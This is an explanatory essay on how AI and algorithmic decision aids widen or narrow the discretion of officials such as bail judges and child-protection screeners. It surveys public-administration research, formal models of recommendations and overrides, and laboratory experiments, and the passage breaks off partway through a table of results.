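# How AI decision support changes the scope of human discretion

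## What discretion is and how a decision aid can change it

Judges set bail, caseworkers choose which families to visit, doctors pick treatments and managers decide whom to hire. More and more of them make these decisions with software that gives them a risk level, advice or a summary of the file. A decision aid is any software that informs a decision that a person formally makes. Some aids apply rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The newest use language models, which produce text in response to a request.

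Discretion is the range of choices a person is both allowed and able in practice to make by their own judgement. A decision aid widens discretion when it increases the evidence, options or viewpoints a person uses without making it harder to depart from the advice. It narrows discretion when it reduces the evidence, options or viewpoints they use, or makes it harder to depart from the advice. Whether a tool widens discretion is a separate question from whether it improves decisions. A caseworker with plenty of discretion can use it badly, and software that restricts a prejudiced official may well lead to better decisions.

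### Formal authority and practical ability

Many studies of officials use a definition of discretion from the legal scholar K. C. Davis, which *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) quotes in a review of how different disciplines use the term. Davis says officials have discretion when the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose what to do, or whether to do anything. The word "effective" matters because the limits that bind a person in practice may differ from those in the statute. Hupe also reports a distinction from Tony Evans's research on social workers between de jure discretion, which is the official right to decide, and de facto discretion, which is the power to act, whether or not anyone has officially recognised it.

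An officer's legal power to decide can differ from her power in practice. She may waive a rule without the authority to do so because nobody checks. She may also have full authority but lack the time or information to use it, or know that her boss will not back her up. Decision aids mostly raise this second problem, since software can remove her practical power while leaving her legal power unchanged.

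*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how, by the early 1980s, the officers who handled Dutch student grants were still formally responsible for assessing every application, but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new statute confirmed this arrangement only in 1986. Courts and legislatures have their own tests for whether a human has really taken part in a decision, but a signature is weak evidence that the signer had discretion in the sense used here.

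### From the street to the system

The political scientist Michael Lipsky introduced the term "street-level bureaucrats", which researchers still use, for public workers who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. They include teachers, police officers, welfare workers and the staff of lower courts. Lipsky set out the idea in a 1969 conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, and developed it in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He argued that these workers' decisions and routines, added together, are the public policy. For example, a legislature may promise help to families in need, but if an overloaded office turns away everyone without the right papers, the policy in practice excludes families who lack them.

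Lipsky argued that these workers' caseloads are too large for the individual attention their training calls for, so they process people in batches and, at worst, fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. The fair comparison for a decision aid is therefore a tired worker with a queue of people waiting, who already had less discretion in practice than the formal role allowed.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that in some large agencies these workers had almost disappeared, and that their discretion had moved to the people who design the systems. Their history of the grants office shows how this can happen without anyone deciding that it should. Officers once knew many of the students and estimated parents' incomes themselves. In the mid-1960s the office brought in computers, at first to store information and print decisions. Printed decisions needed templates with fixed categories, and with those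 categories the office could list in advance exactly which facts an assessment required. Each automated step pushed the office to standardise the step before it. After 1986 form processors replaced the officers and typed in what students had written, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. By around 2000 applicants were increasingly entering the data themselves.

System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts still had to interpret the law. They chose the definitions and gave vague terms a fixed meaning in code, and each choice applied to every applicant. In one instance, the administrative court rejected the way they had translated the rules on travel expenses into the grants algorithm.

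The claim's proponents limited its scope. Bovens and Zouridis wrote about "decision-making factories" that handle thousands of similar files under detailed law. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) updated the claim in *Automated Discretion*, adding data analysts to the people who gain discretion and giving as a current case the Dutch child benefit scheme, where computers made 77% of decisions on applications in 2014. They also noted that staff who enter facts into a system can still influence the result, and cited research by Jorna and Wagenaar in which front-line discretion had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. They made no claim about police, social work, schools or courts. For a judge or a child-protection worker, the shift from street to system is therefore a hypothesis to check in the particular agency.

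### Curtailment and enablement

The curtailment thesis is the view that technology shrinks front-line discretion. The rival view, enablement, is that technology gives officials more resources. In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, Goldsmith and Yang (2024) argue that artificial intelligence could enable officials. It could find the passages in a long regulation that bear on a case, help staff see the root causes of a problem and other ways to solve it, and take over routine work so that staff have time for difficult cases. These claims are more a forecast than a finding. Goldsmith and Yang also want managers to see each official's decisions in much more detail. They treat this as a benefit, but caseworkers may not, and an official who expects questions about every unusual choice will probably make fewer of them.

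de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, put the curtailment thesis to an empirical test with 549 inspectors of the Dutch food and product safety authority. They expected automated decision support to make inspectors feel less free, and this feeling in turn to make them stricter and less responsive to circumstances. The first link held: automation went with lower perceived discretion. Automation also went with a more legalistic style, meaning rigid use of rules and an emphasis on sanctions. Yet it went with a more accommodating style too, in which inspectors take account of the opinions of others such as their colleagues, and that was the reverse of the prediction. Perceived discretion explained neither change. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that they found no evidence for curtailment. That is a verdict on the whole causal chain, since inspectors did report less freedom,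 and a survey of how free people feel cannot show which choices were really open to them.

Goldsmith and Yang (2026) reviewed the dispute in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* and found support for both sides, with the effect depending heavily on the task. They propose that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation, professions and citizens. This seems right, but it leaves open what happens to one caseworker with one file. To answer that, it helps to break the decision into its parts.

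### Five parts of a decision

A decision aid can affect which question is asked, what evidence the decision-maker sees, which options are offered, which option is the default, and how hard it is to depart from that default. The same system can widen discretion at one of these points and narrow it at another, which may partly explain why both those who argue that decision aids widen discretion and those who argue that they narrow it have found examples.

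A tool frames a decision through the question, outcome, options and facts it presents. Until 1990, a speeding case in the Netherlands went from a police officer to a prosecutor and sometimes to a judge. According to Bovens and Zouridis, these officials could consider why the driver was speeding, whether it was a repeat offence and whether anyone had been in danger. Cameras and a central collection agency narrowed these considerations to how far the car was above the speed limit. Framing can also widen what people consider. A caseworker assessing danger to a child may think differently about the family if the tool also includes a question about help the parents have requested but never received.

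The argument that decision aids enable discretion is strongest for evidence, because software searches records better than overworked people do. A tool that finds a forgotten medical report, or the one clause in a regulation that fits the case, adds to what the official can weigh. Electronic forms with fixed fields have the opposite effect, since facts that fit no field tend to be left out of the file. A machine-written summary may do both. It lets an official with only ten minutes use a 200-page record, but that official is unlikely to see anything the summary leaves out.

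A program can widen or narrow the options a caseworker sees. It might list support services in the district that a new caseworker has never heard of, or it might show only two buttons when the law allows six courses of action. In the Dutch traffic system, the law itself also narrowed the options. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing, but under the new regime the law no longer allowed this and the organisation had no means of doing it.

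The default is the action that stands if the person does nothing more, or the one that is easiest to take. Officials with the workloads Lipsky described often have no time to do more, so a pre-ticked box can settle many cases. The grants officers' button was a default of this kind. An agency could instead keep each case open by default until the official has entered a first judgement, before she sees the advice. Her own reading of the file then provides a second viewpoint alongside the computer's output.

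Departing from the default or the advice takes time and paperwork, draws a supervisor's attention and exposes the official to blame. If officials must write a justification only when they disagree with the software, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Officials who turn out to be wrong can also point to the advice in their defence only if they followed it. To widen discretion here, a tool has to make departure easier. Software that finds the exception clause and drafts the reasons could cut the time needed to make a lawful exception from an afternoon to ten minutes, so that officials begin to use a power they had always formally held.

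### Four designs and one report

A decision process can use no tool, let a rule make the decision automatically, or fall somewhere in between. A hypothetical case shows what changes across this range. A teacher calls a child-protection hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry three days in a row. The call screener must choose between sending an investigator, referring the family to a support service, calling the school again in a week, and closing the report.

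Without a tool, she works from the call and whatever records she can open before the next call. She asks the teacher whether anything has changed at home and learns that the mother has just started working nights. She can choose any of the four options and nobody will question her choice, and she refers the family to the support service. She does not know that a neighbouring county investigated the family two years ago, because she does not have the half hour it would take to find out.

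Next the agency installs a score, which is a prediction shown to the decision-maker, such as a risk level from 1 to 20. The boy's score is 14, which in this imaginary system reflects the chance that a court will place him in foster care within two years. The old investigation has raised it. The screener now has evidence she would have missed, and because the score comes without advice, she has no recommendation to depart from. But the teacher called about food. If the screener reads 14 as a measure of how much help the boy needs today, she has substituted a prediction about foster care for that judgment without noticing. Presentation also matters, because showing the 14 in red brings it closer to advice.

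A recommendation is advice to take a particular action. Producing one takes a policy rule or a value judgement as well as a prediction. Here the agency's managers decide that any score of 12 or more should bring up the word "investigate". The box for "investigate" is then already ticked, and an override, a final decision that departs from the recommendation, requires a written reason, which a supervisor will read. The threshold of 12 reflects a view about how many needless investigations are acceptable for the sake of one child in danger. If the managers had picked 15, the same boy with the same score would have come up as "do not investigate". Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from that of the score with natural experiments, which use a change nobody made for research, such as a new law.

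The screener may still choose the support service, but doing so takes ten minutes and leaves her somewhat open to blame if things go badly. Suppose she ticks the box instead. This is deference if she drops her first judgement without weighing the advice, but not if she opens the old file, thinks again and changes her mind, though the agency's log looks the same in both cases.

Under a binding rule, any score of 12 or more automatically opens an investigation, and the screener only types in the facts. Strictly speaking, the software is no longer a decision aid, because no person formally decides. The screener can only steer the result, in the way Zouridis and colleagues describe, since coding the call as "neglect" rather than "concern about meals" may change the score. The managers who chose 12 as the threshold and the analysts who chose foster care as the outcome to predict have settled what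 happens to this boy without knowing about him.

None of this shows which design is best for the boy. If he is hungry because his mother works nights, sending an investigator frightens a family that needed school breakfasts. But if the neighbouring county had good reason to worry, the screener without a tool has missed a child in danger.

### The case for discretion and the case against

The usual argument for discretion is that people who write rules cannot foresee every case. A person who can look at the whole situation can fit the decision to it and catch errors when the data are wrong or the rule produces an absurd result. Bovens and Zouridis warn that facts that matter for individual justice may be lost when rules are turned into code, so that decisions become arbitrary again because the rules are applied too rigidly. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion,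 and Democratic Administration*, similarly argues that tools based on statistical patterns can mishandle atypical cases and obscure who is responsible.

Officials have also used their discretion unfairly. In the old Dutch grants office, two students in the same position could receive different grants. A girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. De Boer and Raaphorst cite several studies in which automated systems took less account of citizens' individual characteristics than officials did, which made outcomes less unequal. The freedom that lets officials fit a decision to the person also lets them treat people differently for bad reasons, so it is hard to remove one use without the other.

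A person using a decision aid may not combine the strengths of both. Bovens and Zouridis report research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems, programs that apply coded rules, supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because civil servants relied too heavily on the system. This single study of old, rule-based software provides little evidence about modern risk scores, but it is still relevant because nearly every decision aid offers only partial support.

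The arguments so far treat officials one at a time, but Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, considers the agency as a whole. Vredenburgh argues that a government AI system often has more in common with a street-level bureaucrat, particularly an indifferent one, than with a neutral source of information or something like a policymaker, which is how much writing on the ethics of government AI treats it. Human officials differ in their moral dispositions, meaning what they tend to notice and care about when they handle a case. Some concentrate on the citizen in front of them, and others apply the rules as mechanically as they can. When one system shapes every case, the same indifference can spread through the whole agency.

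The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who worked as a receptionist in an antipoverty agency while researching *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), gives a reason to care about this variety. He argues that officials must stay alert to several values at once to implement policy well, but the pressure of daily work rewards those who specialise in one. An agency can perhaps tolerate this as long as its officials specialise in different things, because a colleague, a supervisor or an appeals officer may see what the first official missed. If they all rely on the same software, they are more likely to miss the same thing.

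A critic of discretion could reply that uniformity is the goal, and that no family's fate should depend on which screener picks up the phone. The disagreement depends on whether differences among officials are mostly noise or partly a means of correcting mistakes, which probably varies from one agency to another. The design of the decision aid also matters. Vredenburgh's worry applies fully to a binding rule, but less to a score that officials can weigh and freely set aside, because their own dispositions then still affect the result. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats this as a design requirement: AI is part of the institution's structure, and it should support the moral agency of individual officials without shifting it to other organisations.

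## What formal models predict about recommendations and overrides

A formal model describes a decision with a few quantities, such as the chance of a bad outcome and how bad each mistake would be, and predicts what a person who weighed them would choose. It cannot show what real officials do, but it can show what pattern of decisions researchers should expect to find if, say, fear of blame influences them. The models in this section deal mainly with recommendations, defaults and the disadvantages of departing from them.

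### Changing beliefs and changing costs

Suppose an official must decide whether to release an arrested person until trial or keep them in jail. Advice can change her choice by changing what she believes about the person or how bad a mistake would be for her.

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 10 to a failed release, in which the person misses court or commits a new offence, and a loss of 3 to detention. These losses reflect how she feels about each outcome, so they include blame as well as harm to others. She releases the person if 10 times the risk of failure is less than 3, so her threshold is a risk of 0.3.

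A risk score affects a decision-maker's choice by changing her beliefs. If her threshold for detention is 0.3 and she first puts a person's risk at 0.25, she would release them. If the score then persuades her that the risk is 0.4, she detains them. Her threshold stays the same, and she changes her mind because she has learned something about the risk.

Now suppose she already knows the score, and the agency adds a recommendation to release. If the release goes wrong, she can shift some of the blame to the people who wrote the policy, so her loss from a failed release falls to 6. She releases if the risk multiplied by 6 is less than 3, so her threshold rises to 0.5. She now releases people with a risk between 0.3 and 0.5, whom she would have detained before, although she has learned nothing new about them. A recommendation to detain can have the opposite effect. If releasing someone against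 advice raised her loss from a failed release to 15, her threshold would fall to 0.2.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models how judges set bail, the conditions for release before trial. It assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputation. A judge looks wrong if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but if she keeps the person in jail, nobody can find out whether that was necessary. The model can be tested where judges could already see the risk level before recommendations were introduced. Adding a recommendation should change nothing if it only provides information, but judges should follow recommendations more often if doing so reduces the blame they face for mistakes. Albright estimates that lenient decisions in Kentucky rose by 30–40% for cases near the cut-off, which fits the second prediction.

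Albright also gives anecdotes in which blame works this way. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney set low bail for someone who then committed a lethal crime, and faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. These anecdotes make the mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how common it is.

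Whether the higher threshold is an improvement depends on how much a failed release harms the public. If that harm is 6 and the official had been treating it as 10 because she feared the newspapers, the recommendation corrects her, but if it really is 10, the recommendation makes her careless. Either way, the change in this example is closer to widening her discretion than to narrowing it, because detention carries the same penalty for her as before and she can now release, at less risk to herself, people she always had the authority to release. The agency's log would still show her agreeing with the software more often.

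### The recommendation as a reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a decision-maker who faces an added penalty for departing from an algorithm's advice. It uses a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) depends on the choices of another (the agent). The principal designs the algorithm, and the agent chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. The risky action is better if the person being judged will behave well and worse if not.

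Some facts about the case are available to both the algorithm and the judge. The algorithm also has information from past cases that the judge lacks, while only the judge has information such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The principal first chooses a rule for turning the algorithm's information into a recommendation. The judge then sees the recommendation along with her own information and decides.

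The principal and the judge assign the same basic losses to mistakes, say 3 for a needless detention and 7 for a failed release. Detention counts as a mistake here only if the person would have done well on release, so at a risk of r the expected loss is 3 × (1 − r) from detention and 7 × r from release. These are equal at r = 0.3, which is again the threshold.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty that falls only on the judge, and only when she goes against the recommendation and is wrong. If the algorithm recommended detention and she releases someone whose release fails, her loss might be 12 instead of 7. Her threshold after a recommendation to detain is then 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 0.2. If the algorithm recommended release and she needlessly detains someone, her loss might be 7 instead of 3, and her threshold is then 7 ÷ (7 + 7), or 0.5.

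The blame-sharing example also produced a threshold of 0.5, so a record of decisions may not be enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. Blame-sharing protects the official when she follows the advice, while the other mechanism penalizes her when she departs from it, which is narrowing in the sense used here. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out what happens to officials who depart from the advice and turn out to be wrong.

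McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a mistake might be worse for a decision-maker who went against a recommendation. The first is institutional. Bad outcomes attract audits and lawsuits, and a doctor who ignored a recommendation is harder to defend. They expect this pressure to be stronger for some errors than others, since a doctor who orders an unnecessary test rarely faces an outcry, and a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees how well that person would have worked. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If a judge compares each result with what would have happened had she followed the advice, a mistake made against it feels like a loss. An agency can change its audit rules to reduce the institutional pressure, but if loss aversion is the cause, the effect may remain.

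### Why people follow the advice too much

The extra cost makes the judge follow recommendations more often, even when what she knows justifies an override. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, but she has learned in court that the defendant has a new job and a sister who will drive him to his hearing. She puts the risk at 0.25, which is low enough to release him under the costs she shares with the principal. But the extra cost lowers her threshold for detention to 0.2, so she detains him.

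The penalty matters most when the decision-maker is uncertain how a case will turn out, because she may be wrong whatever she does and agreeing with the algorithm at least protects her. If she knows how the case will turn out, she cannot make a mistake, so the penalty does not matter. McLaughlin and Spiess also expect people with less experience, or less information about a case, to depend more on the recommendation.

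In the basic model, the penalty provably cannot improve decisions. It can make a recommendation worse than none at all when the penalty is very large and the algorithm has much less information than the judge. Without the penalty, a recommendation that the judge interprets correctly cannot make decisions worse.

In the paper's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each have a separate reading of the case between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A release fails whenever the two readings add up to 1 or more. If a needless detention counts as a loss of 3 and a failed release as a loss of 7, a judge on her own releases people when her reading is 0.3 or less, and the average loss is 1.05 per case. Suppose the algorithm then recommends detention whenever its reading is above 0.5, and release otherwise. A sensible judge who isn't afraid to depart from the advice releases people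 up to a reading of 0.65 if the advice is to release, but only up to 0.15 if it is to detain. The average loss falls by half, to about 0.53.

If a failed release against advice carries an extra penalty of 5 for the judge, she releases people only up to 0.10 after a recommendation to detain, and the average loss rises by about 0.01. Even if she never released anyone against advice, the average loss would be 0.64, compared with 1.05 without the algorithm. A tool can therefore discourage overrides and still improve decisions, as long as it contributes enough information. The example favors the algorithm by assuming that it has as much information as the judge.

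### Giving less advice

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest several ways to reduce the distortion. The simplest is to have the algorithm give a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily. If judges are afraid to release someone against a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention only at a higher risk. They prove this for small penalties and under some technical conditions. In the example above, with a penalty of 5, the algorithm's best cut-off rises only from 0.50 to about 0.51, so this remedy helps very little.

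The best advice also differs from the decision the algorithm should make if it were in charge. The algorithm in the example should detain everyone with a reading above 0.3 if it decides alone. When it advises a judge who has her own information and no fear of departing from its advice, its best cut-off is 0.5, because that gives her the most information. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, reach a related conclusion. Most systems recommend the best decision as if people always followed recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead compute recommendations on the assumption that people will follow them only part of the time, and show that this advice is guaranteed to improve on the policy the decision-makers already followed.

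Another remedy is to let the algorithm answer "don't know". This third answer gives the judge more information, since it signals a middling risk. It also leaves her with no recommendation to depart from, so she can use her own judgement without a penalty. In the example, adding it reduces the average loss from about 0.53 to 0.35 even when there is no penalty for departing from a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with this option, some way of giving advice does at least as well on average as either the judge or the algorithm alone. The result depends on the judge not being blamed for what she decides after a "don't know". If a supervisor later asks why she released someone whom the system "could not clear", that answer is in effect a recommendation to detain.

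Scores can create the same problem without an explicit recommendation. A doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test, and fear the consequences of not ordering it. The model implies that the agency should not add a recommendation if people already see the score, because it would add no information and only distort the choice. If the score itself acts as a recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding mid-range scores, which help least and leave cases where the person's own information may be decisive.

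Hiding scores has mixed effects on discretion. The doctor can depart from the expected course more easily, but she has less evidence, and someone else has decided what she should not see. McLaughlin and Spiess judge this remedy by the average quality of decisions, which it can improve. An official who wants all the evidence might still object.

Some of these conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the principal and the judge agree about the basic costs. If a judge detains people far too readily and the algorithm mostly recommends release, her reluctance to depart from its advice may improve her decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a cost that applies to every departure, mistaken or not, such as having to fill in a form. In the example with costs of 3 and 7, suppose that the paperwork for releasing someone against advice costs the judge 4. She then detains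 someone she knows is harmless, because a needless detention costs her only 3. The original model never predicts this, because it adds a cost only to mistaken departures, and a judge who is certain does not expect to be mistaken.

### Overrides as a limited budget

McLaughlin and Spiess treat each case separately, but overriding the software in one case may make it harder for an official to do so in later ones. Her supervisor may question more than a few exceptions a month, or the service she prefers may have few places. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this limit in *Budgeting Discretion* by giving an official a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods.

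In each period, two households need help and there is one place. By default, it goes to the household that is worse off. If the other household would benefit more, the official can override the default, and the gain is the difference between the two benefits. There is nothing to gain from an override when the worse-off household would also benefit more.

The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose an official has two periods and one override. In each period, the default has a 50% chance of being right. Otherwise, the gain from overriding is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If she keeps the override for the last period, she will use it for any gain, so it is worth half the average of 2 and 10, which is 3. Her threshold in the first period is therefore 3, so she overrides for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2.

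This policy gives her an expected total gain of 4.75. If she used the override at the first opportunity, she would expect 4.5. With an override available in both periods, she would expect 6, so the limit lowers her expected gain by 1.25 even when she uses the override perfectly. The threshold generally falls when she has more overrides left.

In the model, override logs understate how often the official disagrees with the software. In the first period she thinks the default is wrong half the time, but she overrides it only a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases of disagreement, she has weighed the advice and rejected it but follows it anyway. A log would count these cases as agreement, and a critic might mistake them for deference. An agency would have to ask its staff for their first judgement to learn how often they disagreed with the software.

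The main theoretical result of Pokharel and colleagues, which they call behavioural invariance, is that how often the official overrides does not depend on the overall size of the gains. If every gain in the example were ten times as large, she would choose between 20 and 100 with a threshold of 30, and she would make the same choices. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit changes nothing either, because only the difference between households matters.

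The spread of the gains does matter. Suppose the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10. The average is still 6 and the threshold is still 3, but now both gains exceed it, so the official overrides the first time she disagrees. She acts earlier when most cases matter about equally than when a few matter far more than the rest. Two offices with the same software, staff and limit on overrides could therefore have good reason to use their overrides at different rates. A manager who compared only the rates might wrongly conclude that one office was timid.

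The proof assumes that gains are independent across periods and follow the same pattern, differing only in scale or starting point. It also assumes that the official knows this pattern, whereas a new caseworker who has never seen a gain of 10 has no reason to save her override for one.

### Placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compare their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support and has fewer places. The caseworkers had no formal tool for ranking households and received no recommendations, so the researchers had to reconstruct a default. They trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict placements from 34 facts about each household. They treated its prediction as the office's usual practice and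 counted any other placement as an override.

By this measure, caseworkers departed from the usual practice in 21.3% of placements. The rate was 23.4% when the tree had two levels of questions and 19.7% when it had six. Some of these "overrides" are probably cases in which the tree misidentified the usual practice, but the researchers cannot estimate how many because nobody wrote that practice down.

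Overrides varied with the availability of places, measured by how many households had recently left each service. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would put a household in a shelter against the usual practice were 19% lower. When about six more than usual had left the shelters, those odds were 16% higher. Overrides in the other direction, from an expected shelter place to transitional housing, were less common when shelter places opened up and somewhat more common when transitional places did, though the last result could be due to chance.

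The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower at weekends. They were lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal financial year begins. This pattern resembles the early use of overrides that the model predicts when most cases matter about equally.

Pokharel and colleagues caution that the calendar results are only descriptive. Fewer staff work at weekends, so difficult cases may wait until Monday, and a household that has waited may differ from one that arrives on a Wednesday. They also tested whether the number of places still available mattered more as the year went on, as it might if caseworkers were rationing a yearly budget, and found no evidence that it did. The link with available places is a little more informative, but one could predict it without the model by assuming that scarcity affects decisions.

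The data are weak evidence about decision aids, because no caseworker in St. Louis was disagreeing with a computer and nobody had set a limit on departures from the usual practice. The records do show that caseworkers' departures from routine varied with the housing places available. If an agency installs a tool in the same year that it opens a new housing project, a change in its override rate may have nothing to do with the tool.

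### Evidence the models take for granted

All of these models start after the official has gathered her information. In Albright's model, the judge already has the facts of the case and the risk level. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, what the judge learns in the courtroom does not depend on the algorithm's recommendation. The caseworker in the budget model sees the exact gain from an override, without any effort, before she decides. Real officials have to decide whether to make another phone call or open another file, and a decision aid can influence that choice.

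A recommendation can change which defendants an official investigates, even if it gives her no information about them. Suppose she detains anyone whose risk she puts above 0.3. She puts one defendant's risk at 0.35, and a call to his employer would move her estimate to either 0.25 or 0.45. The call is worth making because good news would lead her to release him. If a recommendation to release raises her threshold to 0.5, she will release him whatever the employer says, so she has no reason to call. The effect is reversed for a defendant at 0.45. Under the old threshold she would have detained him whatever she heard, but now she would release him unless she calls and bad news from his employer raises her estimate to 0.55.

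A tool can also direct attention more openly, by highlighting an old police report or leaving the employer's number off the screen. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Boyaci and colleagues that models how a machine's advice affects a person with limited attention. But a model needs information about what people overlook and how much effort it takes them to look, which only observation or experiment can provide.

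The models also fix the question and the options in advance. The judge chooses between release and detention, and the caseworker chooses between two households or two kinds of housing. Neither can discover that a text message before the hearing would get the defendant to court, or that a family needs help with its rent instead of a housing placement. The models therefore do not capture how a tool changes an official's discretion by suggesting or hiding such options, however large the effect.

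## Laboratory experiments on framing, defaults and alternative designs

In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups of people the same cases and change only the software they use. This lets researchers test the formal models' assumption that a score changes what an official believes about a case but not her aims. They can also test unusual designs, including some that give no recommendation and one that removes most of the options.

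### Whether a score changes what people care about

Advocates of risk scores often argue that better predictions lead to better decisions, because officials remain free to weigh risk against everything else. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this argument with 2,140 members of the public, recruited online in May 2020. About half of them decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements, meant for people on low incomes who cannot get an affordable bank loan. Both decisions involve conflicting aims. A judge who detained everyone would prevent missed court dates but take away people's liberty, and an official who refused every poor applicant would prevent defaults but defeat the purpose of the loans.

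Some participants saw only a short profile of each defendant or borrower. Others also saw a score showing, in steps of 10%, the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that the borrower would default. The score came with no advice on what to do.

Green and Chen also needed to know how risky each defendant or applicant seemed to the participants. They could not ask the people who were making decisions, because the question would have made them think about risk. They asked a quarter of the participants only to estimate risks and the rest only to decide. They then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the decision-makers' perceived risk, with separate averages for people who had seen the score and people who had not. If a score changes only beliefs about risk, people who perceive the same risk should make the same decisions with or without it.

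In the loan setting, participants who saw the score estimated the risk of default at 24.3% on average, compared with 38.5% among those who did not, and their estimates were more accurate. Yet they rejected 23.1% of applications, compared with 22.1% without the score, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who saw the score were more cautious at the same perceived risk. When they thought an applicant had a 30% risk of default, the chance that they would reject the application was 18.8%, compared with 8.7% for those who had not seen the score. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the risk estimates, but it was 23.2% when the simulations also included the added caution.

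In decisions about defendants, by contrast, participants who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, a defendant's chance of detention was 6.3 percentage points lower with the score, but at 60% it was 8.7 points higher. Detention fell overall, but it fell more for white defendants than for Black defendants, whose perceived risk was higher on average. In the simulations, this widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. The shift also reduced the detention of people who would have done well on release, so it is not clear that decisions became worse.

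Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Some of the apparent extra caution in the loan result may come from decision-makers neglecting the score. Participants who estimated risks could earn up to a dollar for accuracy and answered on the same scale as the score, so they had good reason to move their estimates towards it. Those who made decisions had no such incentive. If they attended less to the score, they still thought the applicants were fairly risky, which would look like caution. Green and Chen could not check this without asking the decision-makers about risk.

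If this interpretation is right, a score can narrow discretion through framing alone. Participants received no recommendation, and disagreeing with the score brought no penalty or extra work. But the score drew their attention to one of the two aims, and they gave that aim more weight. In terms of the formal models, their threshold for refusing a loan fell without any change in blame or paperwork.

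### Telling cases apart and leaning towards an answer

Signal detection theory is a more direct way to look for a change of threshold. It describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell its presence from its absence, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. A simple count of correct answers mixes the two together.

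Suppose a child-protection office receives 200 reports, and in 100 of them the child is in danger. The screener forms an impression of danger from each report. Her impression is usually stronger when the danger is real, but the impressions from safe and dangerous cases overlap, because some safe families look worrying and some dangerous ones look calm. She can reduce the overlap by learning to read reports better, which raises her sensitivity. Otherwise she can only choose how strong an impression has to be before she sends an investigator.

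Ruth readily sends investigators, to 84 of the 100 children in danger but also to 50 of the 100 who are safe. Omar wants stronger evidence, so he investigates 50 of the children in danger and only 16 of those who are safe. Each is right in 134 of the 200 cases, or 67%, but 50 of Ruth's 66 errors are needless investigations, while 50 of Omar's 66 are failures to investigate a child in danger.

Sensitivity and the criterion can be calculated from the hit rate H, the share of real cases to which a person says yes, and the false alarm rate F, the share of other cases to which they say yes. A function called Z turns each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formulas are:

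- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Ruth's sensitivity is 1 − 0 = 1, and Omar's is 0 − (−1) = 1, so they are equally good at telling the cases apart. Ruth's criterion is −0.5, so she leans towards yes, and Omar's is +0.5, so he leans towards no. If a new decision aid made Omar decide as Ruth does, an evaluation that measured only accuracy would find no effect, even though investigators would have visited 34 more safe families and 34 more children in danger would have received help.

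### Five designs for one task

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this theory to compare decision aids. They recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom and kept 290 after exclusions. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some words misleadingly seemed to belong together, so people could accept a false theme or miss a real one. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

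Benk and Miller randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group had no software, and the others used outputs that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, a language model, and adjusted to be right 70% of the time. The table shows how far each group's criterion differed from that of the group without software. A negative number means that people needed less evidence to say that the theme was present.

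| Design | What participants received | Difference in criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The words alone | – |
| Recommendation | A yes or no answer | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | The answer, reasons and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
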